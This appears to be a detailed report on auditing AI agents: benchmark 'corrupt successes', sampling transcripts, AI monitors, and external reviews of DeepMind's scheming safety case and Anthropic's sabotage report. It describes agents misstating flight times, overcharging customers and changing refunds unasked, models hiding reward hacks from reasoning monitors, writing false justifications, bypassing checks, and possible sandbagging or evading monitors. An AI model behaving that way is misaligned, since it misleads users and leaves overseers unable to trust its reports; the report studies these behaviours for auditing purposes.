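U′ = U × I₁ × I₂ × I₃ × I₄ × I₅ × I₆

U is 1 if the benchmark counts the task as a success, and each I is 1 if the transcript passes the corresponding check. A single failed check makes the whole score, U′, equal 0. The researchers call a task with U = 1 and U′ = 0 a "corrupt success".

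They tested three models from 2025 on retail and airline tasks, with four attempts at each task.

| Agent | Tasks | Success rate | Success rate with all six checks | Successes that were corrupt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Retail | 79% | 58% | 27% |
| GPT-5 | Airline | 60% | 44% | 27% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | Retail | 61% | 27% | 56% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | Airline | 48% | 30% | 38% |
| Mistral-Large-3 | Retail | 68% | 16% | 76% |
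| Mistral-Large-3 | Airline | 40% | 9% | 78% |

The checks changed the ranking. Mistral's model scored higher than Kimi's on retail tasks by the ordinary success rate but lower by the adjusted one. The checks affected reliability even more. GPT-5 completed 58% of the retail tasks on all four attempts, but only 24% when every attempt also had to pass the checks.

### Which violations mattered

Neither headline rate measures harm. In the AgentPex study, the most common violation was writing to the customer and using a tool in the same message, which accounted for 449 of the 723 violations. A software engineer may have a good reason for that rule, but breaking it does the customer no obvious harm. In 11 cases, Claude did arithmetic without the calculator tool that the instructions required. That is riskier, although the answer can still be correct.

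The agent with fewer violations can even be the riskier one. The agent o4-mini averaged 80.6 for following rules about the order of steps, against Claude's 59.2. Yet o4-mini was the only one of the three agents that changed customers' accounts without first verifying their identity, which it did seven times. An auditor choosing an agent for a bank should probably care more about those seven cases than about Claude's 449 badly timed messages.

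Many of the violations that Cao and colleagues found were more serious. One agent told a customer that a flight left at 5 p.m. when the tool had returned 11 p.m. Another charged a customer $209 after the customer had agreed to $69. A third looked up a customer who claimed to be a Gold member and saw that she had a regular membership, but still called her a Gold member in its summary for a human colleague. That colleague might well have given her compensation she wasn't entitled to. The benchmark scored all three conversations as complete successes.

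The outcomes in these cases were bad, so they are not examples of poor process with a good outcome. A customer who arrives at the airport six hours early has had a bad outcome, but the benchmark missed it because it checked the database and not what the agent had said. The transcript review was useful mostly because the outcome measure was too narrow. A better measure, such as comparing what customers were told with what they got, would have caught some of the same errors.

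The conversation about the 11 p.m. flight also contains a real example of poor process with a good outcome. The customer asked for his refund as a certificate. When the system refused, the agent switched to a gift card without asking him. The gift card happened to be the payment method the task called for, so the result was right, but an agent that switches without asking could send another customer's money to the wrong place.

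Sometimes the benchmark was at fault. In one task, a customer with a family emergency wanted to cancel a ticket, which the policy did not allow. GPT-5 correctly refused and eventually offered her a new booking, which the policy did allow. The simulation ended with the message in which she accepted, before GPT-5 could book anything, and GPT-5 received full marks because the database had not changed. If it had made the booking, it would have scored zero. Its one real mistake was trying to transfer her to a human after she had refused a transfer, and this did not affect its score.

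Cao and colleagues acknowledge that their method treats every violation as equally disqualifying and suggest weighting violations by risk. Some benchmarks already treat serious errors differently. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) describes a test of legal work in which a model loses all credit for an assignment on the main measure if it makes one serious factual mistake, such as making up a citation.

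### How reliable the automated judges were

Both studies relied on an AI model to find the violations, so the accuracy of their rates depends on the accuracy of that model's judgments. Cao and colleagues checked these judgments more thoroughly. They read all 131 airline conversations that the model had marked as corrupt successes and confirmed between 93.8% and 95.2% of them, depending on the agent. Leaving out the false alarms would lower the airline rates in the table by only two to four points. They also agreed with 89.3% of the model's judgments in a separate sample of 150.

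These checks provide little evidence about violations that the judge missed. The judge was GPT-5, which was also one of the three agents, and it might have been more lenient with its own transcripts. The share of false alarms was about the same for all three agents, but leniency would show up as missed violations, and the researchers did not report a rate for those. GPT-5's lead over the other two agents is therefore less certain than the finding that all three had many corrupt successes.

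Sharma and colleagues used a smaller model, GPT-5 mini, and did a much smaller check, in which human annotators reviewed 13 flagged violations and found no false alarms. With so few cases, that result is consistent with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 20%. The annotators could also see the judge's verdict and score, which may have influenced them. In a separate sample of ten rules extracted by AgentPex, nine fully matched the agent's instructions. The tenth left out a condition, so an agent could be marked down for breaking a rule that did not apply.

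AgentPex can also count the same mistake twice, as a problem with both the output and the order of steps. This lowers the scores but doesn't affect the count of 48 transcripts with at least one violation.

### Equal scores and unequal work

Auditors are often offered a benchmark score instead of evidence about process or outcomes. The research group Epoch AI has compared such scores with experts' judgments of finished work. For this comparison, described in *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave AI models tasks that Epoch's staff do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and judged the results by the standard they apply to people. The models had to gather context and use tools, as an employee would.

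*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, November 2026) reported that none of the six models tested met Epoch's standard for an employee on any task. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra were roughly tied at the top of Epoch's index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. But when people graded the work by hand, GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Fable 5.2.

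The graders could also see some of the reasons. On research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas, settle for a first attempt and have trouble picking out the most important findings. These are faults of process, but an expert can recognize them in the finished product without a transcript. A benchmark that checks a final answer would mostly miss them. Hong and colleagues add that benchmarks favor tasks that are easy to grade, and that developers sometimes train models for the benchmarks.

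Epoch's result is one employer's judgment of its own kind of work. On the day GPT-6.2 Astra came out, OpenAI published a comparison with the opposite ranking. It put GPT-6.2 Astra 5.5 points ahead of Fable 5.2 on Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of professional assignments, according to IBTimes UK. GPT-6.2 Astra's score covered all 122 tasks, while Fable 5.2's covered 113. Depending on the tasks and the grader, the two models are level, Fable 5.2 leads by 17 points, or GPT-6.2 Astra leads by 5.5. A hospital or law firm that wants to know which model would do its work better should have its own experts grade a sample of that work.

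### When the record stops matching the work

Process evidence is also less reliable when the people or systems under review have an incentive to change the record. Training can create this problem in AI models without anyone intending it.

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it for signs of misbehavior such as reward hacking. In reward hacking, a model takes a shortcut that earns a high score in training without doing the task properly. For example, it might write a program that recognizes the test cases and prints the expected answers. A reviewer can catch the shortcut if the model discusses it in its reasoning.

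*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which Google accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts to the model's written reasoning. A model can avoid such a penalty by giving up the shortcut or by no longer mentioning it, and training rewards both equally. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the figures from Google's longer *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). The run was small and not part of any released model.

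| Measure | Change during the run |
|---|---|
| Words about hacking in the written reasoning | Fell by 61% |
| Signs of hacking in the solutions themselves | Rose by 26% |
| Share of hacks that the reasoning did not mention | Rose from 11.2% to 36.4% |

An auditor who read only the reasoning would have seen a large improvement while the behavior got worse. If the 26% is growth in the number of hacks, then for every 100 hacks at the start there were 126 at the end, and the number of silent ones roughly quadrupled, from 11 to 46.

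In a similar Google run where the reasoning was hidden from the penalty calculation, the model went on mentioning hacks at about the same rate, so the penalty probably caused the silence. *Gemini 4 Argon*, thezvi's commentary on the safety report, quotes Google's policy of not training directly against its monitors, so that the reasoning stays informative. It warns that indirect pressure may still make reasoning harder to monitor.

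People respond to similar incentives. If a hospital disciplines nurses for every override they explain in the log, they will probably write shorter explanations, and the auditor will have less information about the cases that matter most.

Even without a penalty, written reasoning is an incomplete record. Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026), a Brazilian news report, describes a 2025 experiment in which Anthropic's researchers gave two models hints about the answers to test questions. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it only 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39%. The researchers also ran an experiment that rewarded the models for following hints to wrong answers, and the models often wrote false justifications for those answers. Later work by Zaman and Srivastava found that a hint can shape the written steps without being named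 in them, so failing to mention a hint is not always deception.

A plausible account can also mislead the reviewer. Exame describes a simulation in which GPT-6.2 Astra monitored the older GPT-6 Astra. The monitor missed 19% of the transcripts with a violation when it had only a log of the agent's actions, and 51% when it also had the full written reasoning. OpenAI did not say how many transcripts the simulation included or why the monitor did worse with the reasoning. In other researchers' tests, reading the reasoning exposed problems that the actions alone did not. Still, an auditor who has both the actions and the reasoning should probably form a view from the actions first, then check the model's explanation against its tool calls, files and test results.

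## Choosing which work products to examine

Even an auditor with full access to a developer's records can read only a small part of them. *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) describes an evaluation in which an AI agent attempted each of 40 computer-security challenges ten times, producing 400 transcripts of up to 2.5 million tokens (words or parts of words) each. The guide, written by staff of the UK and US government AI institutes and several research groups, calls reading every transcript impractical for large datasets. The auditor therefore has to choose which records to read, and what the findings mean depends on how those records were chosen.

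### Code review in open-source AI projects

Developers have the same problem with their own code. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) measured how well human review has kept up with the volume of code. The study used 2,135 public code repositories belonging to 224 organizations that develop AI, and compared early 2024, before agents wrote much code, with October 2025 to June 2026. It counted pull requests, which are proposed changes that colleagues can comment on before they are merged into the project, and covered between 54,000 and 162,000 merged pull requests per quarter.

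By the second quarter of 2026, 17% of submitted changes carried traces of AI use, such as a coding tool's signature. The true share is probably higher, since many tools leave no trace. The median regular contributor submitted 183% more code than in early 2024.

| | Early 2024 | June 2026, no AI detected | June 2026, AI detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merged changes with a human review | 77% | 79% | 71% |
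| Human comments per 1,000 lines | 3.96 | 1.82 (46% of early 2024) | 1.44 (36% of early 2024) |
| Lines per reviewed change | 366 | 603 | 772 |
| Comments per reviewed change | 1.4 | 1.1 | 1.1 |

The review rate for changes without detected AI use stayed near 80% throughout, while comments per line fell by more than half. The lower review rate for AI-assisted changes may reflect a few busy projects, because weighting projects by their number of regular contributors removes the gap. The table leaves out 42 accounts that each merged at least 300 changes in at least one quarter. People reviewed about half of these accounts' changes in early 2024 and 20% in June 2026, although the rate fell less in projects that were active throughout.

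Comments are an imperfect measure of attention, because a reviewer can read a change closely and have nothing to add, or approve it unread. Much of the fall also comes from longer changes, since comments per change fell by only about a quarter (see the last two rows of the table, calculated from the paper's totals). The line count includes automatically generated files, which few people would read anyway, and the comment count omits reviewers' overall summaries and anything they said in meetings. Bodkin and colleagues therefore treat a falling comment rate as a reason to look more closely at a team's work, but not as proof that nobody understands the code.

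### How many artifacts to examine

Suppose a share f of a developer's artifacts contain a fault, and the auditor examines n of them, chosen at random. As in the rule of three, the chance that all n are sound is (1 − f)ⁿ. The detection probability P, the chance of finding at least one fault, is therefore

P = 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

Solving for n gives

n = ln(1 − P) / ln(1 − f)

If 5% of artifacts are faulty, an auditor needs to examine 45 of them to have a 90% chance of finding at least one fault (n = ln(0.10) / ln(0.95) = 44.9). Bodkin and colleagues calculated such sample sizes for their proposed comprehension audits, in which developers explain their work to an independent auditor. The last column below extends their table.

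| Fault rate | 50% detection | 90% detection | 99% detection | 90% detection if the reviewer notices 60% of faults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 14 | 45 | 90 | 76 |
| 10% | 7 | 22 | 44 | 38 |
| 25% | 3 | 9 | 17 | 15 |

The original table assumes that a reviewer who examines a faulty artifact always notices the fault. If the reviewer notices it only with probability s, each audit finds a fault with probability f·s, and the formula becomes

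n = ln(1 − P) / ln(1 − f·s)

If 5% of artifacts are faulty (f) and reviewers notice 60% of the faults they examine (s), each randomly chosen artifact has a 3% chance (f·s) of revealing a fault. The auditor then needs to examine 76 artifacts for a 90% chance of detecting at least one fault. Examining only 45 would lower that chance to 75%. The 60% is illustrative, and auditors can measure the real rate by testing reviewers on known faults.

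Having a second reviewer read each artifact increases the share of faults noticed. Two reviewers who each notice 60% of faults, independently of each other, would together notice 84%. They would need to examine 54 artifacts instead of the 76 that one reviewer would need, but this would take 108 readings instead of 76. If the only aim is to find at least one fault, it is more efficient to read more artifacts once each.

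The formula also assumes a large supply of artifacts. If a team finished only 60 artifacts and three were faulty, a perfect reviewer would need to examine just 32 to have a 90% chance of finding at least one faulty artifact.

### What a clean sample establishes

If all 45 artifacts appear sound, an auditor with a perfect reviewer can be 95% confident that the fault rate is below 6.4%. With a reviewer who notices 60% of faults, the limit is 10.7%. If 40 of a company's 2,000 artifacts were faulty (2%), even a perfect reviewer would have a 40% chance of finding no faults in a sample of 45.

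Reviewers can't learn much about the rate from a single fault either. One in 45 is 2.2%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from below 0.1% to about 12%.

Veterinary researchers, who test samples of animals to show that a herd is free of disease, have dealt with this problem for longer. *Use of a voluntary testing program to study the spatial epidemiology* concerns Johne's disease, an intestinal infection, in Minnesota dairy herds. The researchers assumed that the test detected only 52% of infected cows. They excluded herds that had no positive results but too few tests to be reliably called disease-free. An auditor who finds no faults in ten transcripts should be equally reluctant to call a system sound.

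A clean result also covers only the faults reviewers looked for. If they checked 45 test reports for missing age groups, they have learned little about whether the test data had leaked into the training data.

### Random, stratified and risk-based selection

| Method | How the auditor chooses | What the auditor can estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Random | Every artifact has the same chance of selection | The overall fault rate, though rare groups may hardly appear |
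| Stratified | The auditor divides artifacts into groups and chooses at random within each | The rate in each group, and the overall rate after weighting |
| Risk-based | The auditor picks the artifacts that look most suspicious | Which faults exist, but not how common they are |

Risk-based selection finds faults faster than random selection when the warning signs predict faults well. Dubois and colleagues suggest examining runs that succeeded in suspiciously few steps, and agents that solved hard tasks while failing easier ones. If 25% of the artifacts with such signs have faults, compared with 5% of all artifacts, auditing nine of them gives about the same chance of finding a fault as auditing 45 chosen at random.

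But the 25% applies only to the suspicious artifacts. *MALT dataset of natural and prompted behaviors* (2025), from METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, contains 10,919 agent transcripts, including 103 in which a model bypassed a task's rules unprompted. These counts don't give the rate of cheating, because METR's staff had searched for it using keywords and unusual scores. METR warns against using the labels to estimate how common such behavior is.

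The US tax agency, the IRS, selects some tax returns for audit at random and others because it has reason to suspect them. *Algorithmic Fairness and Vertical Equity* (2022) reports that the agency examined about 71,900 returns from a stratified random sample between 2010 and 2014, and audited about 791,900 suspect returns in 2014 alone. The paper uses the much smaller random sample to train its models, because only that sample represented taxpayers in general.

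Stratified selection lets an auditor concentrate on important work and still estimate the overall fault rate. Suppose a developer has 900 routine changes and 100 safety-critical ones. The auditor examines 30 of each and finds one faulty routine change and six faulty critical ones. Each routine change in the sample represents 30 changes, and each critical one represents 3.3, so the estimated overall fault rate is (1 × 30 + 6 × 3.3) / 1,000, or 5%. Without this weighting, the estimate would be 7 in 60, or 11.7%.

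This weighting works only if every artifact had a known, nonzero chance of being selected. *Don't Match the Noise* (2026) sets out this condition for statistical estimates from audited samples, and also warns that small chances of selection produce large weights. In the example, one more faulty routine change would raise the estimate from 5% to 8%.

Auditors can combine the methods. Bodkin and colleagues want some audits to be random or stratified, with results reported separately from those of risk-based audits. Their auditors may drop a suspicious case after a first look, but must complete every randomly selected audit. The random audits also test the warning signs, which are useless if work without them turns out to be faulty just as often as work with them.

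### Faults that come in clusters

AI agents often share instructions, and a flaw in those instructions can affect them all, which would violate Bodkin and colleagues' assumption that faults occur independently. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (2026) reports an experiment in which agents received programming problems with a faulty test that they could pass only by breaking the rules. Among agents working alone, 7% cheated, compared with 33% of agents in teams in the first round, before they could see any teammate's work. The researchers traced the difference to one sentence in the team instructions about accepting code that passes the visible tests. When agents working alone received the same sentence, 30 of 68 cheated.

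Problems can also cluster around particular users. In *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, the research group Transluce used an AI model to examine 8,600 real coding sessions. In 1.9% of the sessions from a public dataset, the agent seriously weakened or bypassed a check on its work. Almost half of these cases came from one user, possibly because that user had set many explicit review rules that the agent could break.

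When faulty work is clustered in a few teams, an auditor who saves time by choosing some teams and examining several artifacts from each is less likely to find it. If all the faulty work comes from one of 20 teams, an auditor who picks five teams at random has a 75% chance of missing it, however many artifacts they examine from each. Clustering doesn't reduce the chance of detection if the auditor draws artifacts at random from the whole collection.

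*Preparation for a potential outbreak of bluetongue virus in Ireland* shows how allowing for clusters increases the sample size. The planners assumed that the virus had reached 5% of cattle herds and 30% of the animals in each infected herd. To have 95% confidence of detecting it at both levels, they needed nine animals from each of 62 herds, or 558 animals. By the formula above, a random sample of all cattle would need only 199 animals, but vets might have to visit almost as many farms. An AI auditor faces the same tradeoff between reading more transcripts and learning how more teams work.

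### Missing and polished artifacts

A random sample represents only the list from which the auditor drew it, so if a developer leaves a project off the list, a larger sample will not reveal it. Auditors can reduce this risk by compiling the list themselves from records that are hard to avoid creating, such as code histories and computing bills. Bodkin and colleagues acknowledge that covert projects could escape an audit, but expect leading labs to keep track of any project that uses a lot of computing power.

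Some artifacts are missing for innocent reasons. In the open-source study, 75 repositories were inaccessible, and a common way of tidying code histories erases the traces of AI tools. But replacing missing artifacts with others gives developers a way to hide bad work. It is safer to treat missing artifacts as possible faults. For example, if 40 of 45 artifacts are sound and five are missing, the fault rate in the sample could be from zero to 11%.

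With enough warning, a team can also tidy its records or study code that it had approved without reading. Bodkin and colleagues propose that auditors prepare without telling the team, then give it too little notice to catch up. The auditors would also look for records made during the work, such as design decisions and code histories. An auditor can ask for the version of a test report that existed on the day of release.

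### Sorting artifacts with AI tools

Reviewers now use AI models to decide which work products to read. Dubois and colleagues built a tool to find transcripts in which an agent had refused its task. Searching for words such as "sorry" and "dangerous" missed many refusals. An AI model given written definitions did much better, with an F1 score of 0.998 out of 1 on 400 samples. F1 scores fall with both missed cases and false alarms.

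Refusals are fairly easy to recognize, but detection results are worse for subtler faults. METR tested AI monitors on transcripts of cheating and deliberate underperformance. *ReproBridge* (2026) compared two AI tools' audits of research-code results with human checks. Dong (2026), in *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit*, had an AI model read each program eight times and counted a fault as caught if any reading flagged the program.

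| Study | What the tool examined | Faulty items caught | Sound items wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Agent transcripts | 80–90% | 5% |
| *ReproBridge* | Results from research code | 79% and 62% | 0.5% |
| Dong | General code that had passed its visible tests | 30% | 16% |
| Dong | Scientific code | 73% | 36% |

The rows can't be ranked against each other because the tasks differ. Many of METR's examples came from models told to misbehave, and were often obvious. Dong's general programs had already passed some tests, so the remaining faults were harder to find. Results also depend on the reviewing tool's instructions. When these opened with the whole research problem instead of the step under review, the same tool caught 88% of faulty scientific programs but also flagged 69% of sound ones.

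Suppose 200 of 10,000 transcripts contain cheating, and a tool catches 85% of them but also wrongly flags 5% of the rest. It will flag 170 transcripts with cheating and 490 without. Reviewers then have 660 transcripts to read instead of 10,000, but about three-quarters of those 660 are false alarms, and 30 transcripts with cheating go unflagged.

The flagged share, 6.6%, is not the rate of cheating. Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, discuss a standard correction:

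true rate = (flagged share − false-alarm rate) / (catch rate − false-alarm rate)

Here the formula gives (6.6 − 5) / (85 − 5), or 2%, which is right. But if the false-alarm rate were really 6%, the same number of flags would imply a true rate of only 0.8%. Auditors therefore need accurate error rates for their own material.

The correction fails completely when a tool flags nothing, as happened with the food-ordering agent that Zhang and colleagues studied. Human reviewers confirmed 23 defects in 100 conversations, but the automated check flagged none. In a set of 220 conversations, the AI judge had written notes about suspected bugs in 125. It had no suitable category for most of them, so it filed 113 of 114 notes about shopping carts or order confirmation under "brand voice". The check that could fail a conversation did not use the judge's scores or notes.

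Simpler software is sometimes better than an AI model at finding work to examine. In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026), a small statistical model found four to eight times as many agents wrongly claiming success per unit of human effort as the best AI judge did. When it flagged a tenth of the transcripts, however, half its flags were false alarms. In one of Dong's tests, a program that traced reported numbers to their sources caught all 49 inconsistent reports. It caught none of the 25 results that were wrong in the same way everywhere, while the AI model flagged 23 of them.

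### What remains for the human reviewer

Dubois and colleagues recommend that people also check a sample of the transcripts that a tool did not flag. Reading this sample can take as long as reading the flagged transcripts. In the example above, a reviewer would have to read about 700 unflagged transcripts for a 90% chance of finding at least one of the 30 missed cases. A smaller sample can still show that a tool misses most faults.

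People should also read some transcripts from start to finish. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026) compared AI judges with human annotators on 200 samples of coding agents' work. The judges agreed well with people on narrow questions, such as whether an agent had damaged its working environment. They had more trouble deciding whether an agent had followed all its instructions, which requires tracking every action in a long log.

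Omissions are hard for the same reason. Transluce's researchers found that a capable AI judge could sometimes detect that an agent had left out a required review, but only by checking the whole transcript. They also couldn't always tell from a transcript how much a skipped test mattered. To judge that, a reviewer needs to see the rest of the code and know what people use it for.

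## Examining a safety argument and its evidence

After reviewers have read a good sample of transcripts, someone still has to decide whether the system is safe enough to use. A safety case sets out the reasoning behind that decision so that others can check it. It consists of claims about the system, evidence such as test results and records, and arguments for why the evidence supports the claims.

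### A small safety case

Suppose the developer of the hospital triage tool wants to show that it is safe for stroke patients. An invented and much simplified safety case might look like this:

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Main claim | Nurses using the tool will give at most 2% of stroke patients a level less urgent than 2. |
| Claim about the tool | It recommends level 1 or 2 for 95% of stroke patients. |
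| Evidence about the tool | A test on 2,000 past visits by stroke patients. |
| Claim about the nurses | They correct 80% of the tool's mistakes about strokes. |
| Evidence about the nurses | An exercise in which 40 nurses triaged written cases. |
| Argument | The tool gets 5% of stroke patients wrong and nurses miss a fifth of these mistakes, which leaves 1%. |

A reviewer goes through the case line by line looking for defeaters, which are specific doubts that would break a step if true. Some contradict a claim directly. If another hospital found that the tool misjudged 12% of its stroke patients, the figure of 95% would be in doubt. Others give a reason to think the evidence doesn't support the claim. For example, the 2,000 visits may include only patients whose strokes the emergency department recognized. The test would then leave out the strokes that staff overlooked, which might also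 be the ones the tool is most likely to misjudge.

The argument can fail even if both test reports are accurate. Nurses in an exercise know they are being tested, but on a busy night they may trust the tool and correct only 20% of its mistakes. That would leave 4% of stroke patients (5% × 80%) with the wrong level, twice the limit.

A developer can answer a defeater with more evidence, a narrower claim or a change to the system. If some doubt remains, the developer should estimate the risk and explain why it is acceptable.

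### DeepMind's argument about scheming

In 2025, Google DeepMind published a safety case for its model Gemini 2.5 Pro. It concerned scheming, in which a model covertly pursues goals its developers did not intend. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) describes how six outsiders reviewed the safety case.

DeepMind did not try to prove that the model had good goals. It argued that the model could not cause severe harm even if its goals were bad:

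- A misaligned model would need two abilities to cause severe harm. It would have to be as stealthy as the most skilled humans, and it would need at least a basic awareness of its own situation, such as how people were monitoring it.
- Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these abilities.
- Gemini 2.5 Pro therefore cannot cause severe harm.

The conclusion follows if the premises are true, so a reviewer has to examine the premises. DeepMind supported the claim about necessary abilities with published research and its own analysis of threats, and the claim about Gemini with five tests of stealth and eleven of situational awareness.

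The reviewers each spent about one day a week on the case for three months, which added up to roughly four months of full-time work. Between them they knew safety engineering, AI governance, machine learning and model testing, though some had never worked on a safety case. They set out to show that the model was not safe to deploy, because the people who write a safety case tend to look for evidence that confirms it. They had little contact with DeepMind. It clarified the main claim before they began and could comment on a draft near the end, but the published review does not report a reply.

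### First reading, scope and system

Each reviewer first read the case alone and wrote down doubts. The pooled notes already contained most of the problems that the team later developed in detail. Reviewers with more experience of AI and safety work found more problems. When the team reread the notes at the end, it found a few good points that nobody had pursued. One was that DeepMind treated scheming ability as all-or-nothing, although a model might have it in part.

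The team then tried to establish what the case covered.

| Question | What the reviewers found |
|---|---|
| What decision does the case support? | DeepMind may have used it to approve the model's release or published it only as research. |
| What counts as severe harm? | DeepMind set no threshold. The reviewers chose their own: losses above $1 billion, more than 100 deaths, or thousands of casualties from one incident. |
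| What is the system? | It could be the model alone, or the model with its tools, memory and safeguards. |
| Where will people use it? | "Internal deployment" could mean DeepMind or all of Google, which has about 185,000 employees. |
| How long does the case hold? | About four months, for the model's immediate successors, but with no measurable conditions for when it lapses. |

The last question is harder to answer for AI than for most machines. A developer wants its models to plan well and understand their surroundings because customers find such models more useful. So while the safety case is in force, the developer is working to improve some of the same abilities that the model must lack for the case to hold.

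The reviewers drew up their own model of the system with eleven components, including the language model, its memory, its tools, the rules on what it may access, the monitors and the people who review its work. DeepMind's tests covered mainly the language model, but the other components can supply what it lacks. For example, a prompt may describe the monitoring, or the software that runs the agent may combine several harmless-looking actions into a harmful one.

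The reviewers also lacked many of the artifacts that engineers in other safety-critical industries would expect to see alongside a safety case:

- a hazard log, which lists what could go wrong, why, and how badly
- a target for how low the risk must be
- a classification of how critical the system is, which determines how strict the evidence has to be
- a plan that links each safety requirement to a test
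- an estimate of the risk that remains after all precautions

DeepMind had described three threats only informally: sabotage of code, research and decisions. The reviewers saw only what the company had published, so the missing documents may exist internally. Without them, an outsider can conclude less.

### Harm without stealth

Next the reviewers looked for ways a model could cause severe harm, and worked out four types in detail. In one scenario, a Google engineer lets a coding agent change the settings of a cloud service. The automated checks pass and a colleague approves the change. When traffic increases, the service fails for airlines, hospitals and payment companies. To cause this failure, the agent needs to write plausible code, but it doesn't need stealth or awareness of its situation.

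This scenario contradicts DeepMind's main claim as worded, that the model "could not cause severe harm even if it was misaligned", but not the narrower argument in the rest of the paper, which is about harm through scheming. The reviewers recommended that DeepMind either narrow the claim or add arguments that address the other routes to harm.

Two reviewers then checked the logic, each taking one branch of the argument and afterwards criticizing the other's work. The published list has 20 defeaters, half of which DeepMind had already raised. It had acknowledged, for example, that AI systems can act faster than people can supervise them, and that human reviewers may struggle with large volumes of AI-written code. But DeepMind had neither resolved these doubts nor estimated how much risk they left.

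The reviewers' best-known counter-examples concern the need for stealth. DeepMind had reasoned that ordinary oversight stops all but the most skilled employees from sabotaging a company, so a model under similar oversight would need similar skill. Its diagram gave "threat modelling and examples" as the evidence, but the reviewers found only a short paragraph making the comparison with employees. They answered with two cases:

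- In July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. The estimated losses in the UK alone were $2 billion or more.
- In August 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital installed faulty software that sent more than four million orders to the stock market in 45 minutes. The losses exceeded $460 million.

In these cases, people with access to an important system made a change that the usual controls failed to stop, and nobody needed exceptional stealth to do it.

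CrowdStrike is the stronger example, because Knight Capital's loss was less than half of the reviewers' threshold for severe harm. Both cases were accidents, whereas DeepMind was worried about deliberate sabotage, but they still make the premise hard to accept without more evidence. A model trying to cause such a failure could submit the same kind of change, and it would have to hide the change's purpose only until the change took effect.

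### Weighing the test results

To judge DeepMind's tests, two reviewers used confirmation theory, which asks how much more likely a result would be if a claim were true than if it were false:

likelihood ratio = P(result if the claim is true) / P(result if the claim is false)

A ratio of 1 means the result has no bearing on the claim, and a higher ratio means stronger support. If several results are independent, their ratios multiply. Suppose each of Gemini's failures on the eleven situational-awareness tests was twice as likely if the model lacked the ability as if it had it. Eleven independent failures would give a ratio of 2¹¹, or about 2,000. But nine of the tests measured essentially the same thing, whether the model would notice that it had to change a configuration file to finish its task. The reviewers counted about three distinct tests, which would give a ratio of only 8.

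These numbers are illustrative. The reviewers considered the probabilities too subjective to publish ratios, so they used verbal ratings. They found moderate support for the claim that Gemini failed at the abilities tested, and weak support for the claim that it lacked the abilities that would matter in real use. Only two of the five stealth tests gave meaningful support. In those, the model had to hide evidence of its actions or get forbidden content past a monitor.

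The reviewers found this step of little direct use. It made them examine the evidence from several angles, but they learned little from the ratings themselves, and they recommend the step only to teams with time to spare. The discovery about the nine similar tests was more useful, and a reviewer could reach it by reading the test descriptions.

Finally, the team wrote three counter-cases, which are structured arguments that a safety case does not justify its conclusion. In one, they argued that a model might sandbag, or do badly on the tests on purpose, and that DeepMind had acknowledged this possibility without showing how to rule it out. The reviewers also doubted that tests of behavior alone could be enough for such a critical system. Engineers often require failure probabilities of around one in a billion for systems that can cause severe harm. By the rule of three, an auditor would need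 three billion independent trials without a failure to show this by testing.

Another counter-case challenged DeepMind's reliance on human oversight. In one of DeepMind's own tests, models swayed people's decisions without detection between 35% and 56% of the time. The last counter-case was about missing process evidence. DeepMind had tested its product but had said little about how it controls changes to the model, protects its test software from tampering, or keeps commercial pressure from overriding safety concerns.

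Barrett and colleagues judged the case by the standard for a deployment decision, which may be stricter than DeepMind intended. Bloomfield also co-developed the framework they applied, so departures from its rules are weaker evidence of flaws than the counter-examples and the overlapping tests. The reviewers praised DeepMind for publishing its argument and tests, and attributed the gaps to the state of the field. They concluded that DeepMind had not shown Gemini to be safe, but did not conclude that it was dangerous. They might have sent the case back early and asked for the missing documents if they had been in regular contact with the company.

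### METR's first two reviews of Anthropic

METR has had much better access in its reviews of Anthropic's risk reports, in which the company argues in ordinary prose that its models pose little catastrophic risk. METR grades each disagreement as minor if it is very unlikely to change the report's conclusion, significant if it leaves real uncertainty about a claim, and critical if it would probably change the conclusion. It has found no critical issues in its three reviews.

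The earliest report concerned sabotage, in which a model acts on its own in ways that contribute to a later catastrophe. Anthropic judged this risk "very low" but not negligible for Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. METR assessed the report in its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), published in October. Anthropic gave METR an unredacted copy of the report, a draft of its own internal review, sample data from its tests of the models' behavior, and internal evidence about their abilities.

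METR also sent Anthropic a checklist of assumptions to confirm. One was that training had not penalized the model for writing about misbehavior in its reasoning. Such a penalty was the problem in Google's accidental training run. Anthropic first answered that training had put negligible pressure on the written reasoning. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report.

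METR had less success checking other answers, so much of the review depended on Anthropic's good faith. METR asked to interview employees who had not seen the company's replies, but had managed only one interview by publication. That employee's account was broadly consistent with the checklist. METR could not directly verify Anthropic's estimates of how much more computing power it had used than for earlier models.

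An earlier draft of the review listed 6 significant and 17 minor issues. The final version listed 3 significant and 9 minor issues, a few of them new. Anthropic had dealt with many of the earlier issues by revising the report, and Anthropic (2025) confirms that it made edits in response to the reviews. METR agreed that the risk was very low. Its main remaining concern was that a model could learn to hide bad goals without ever writing about them.

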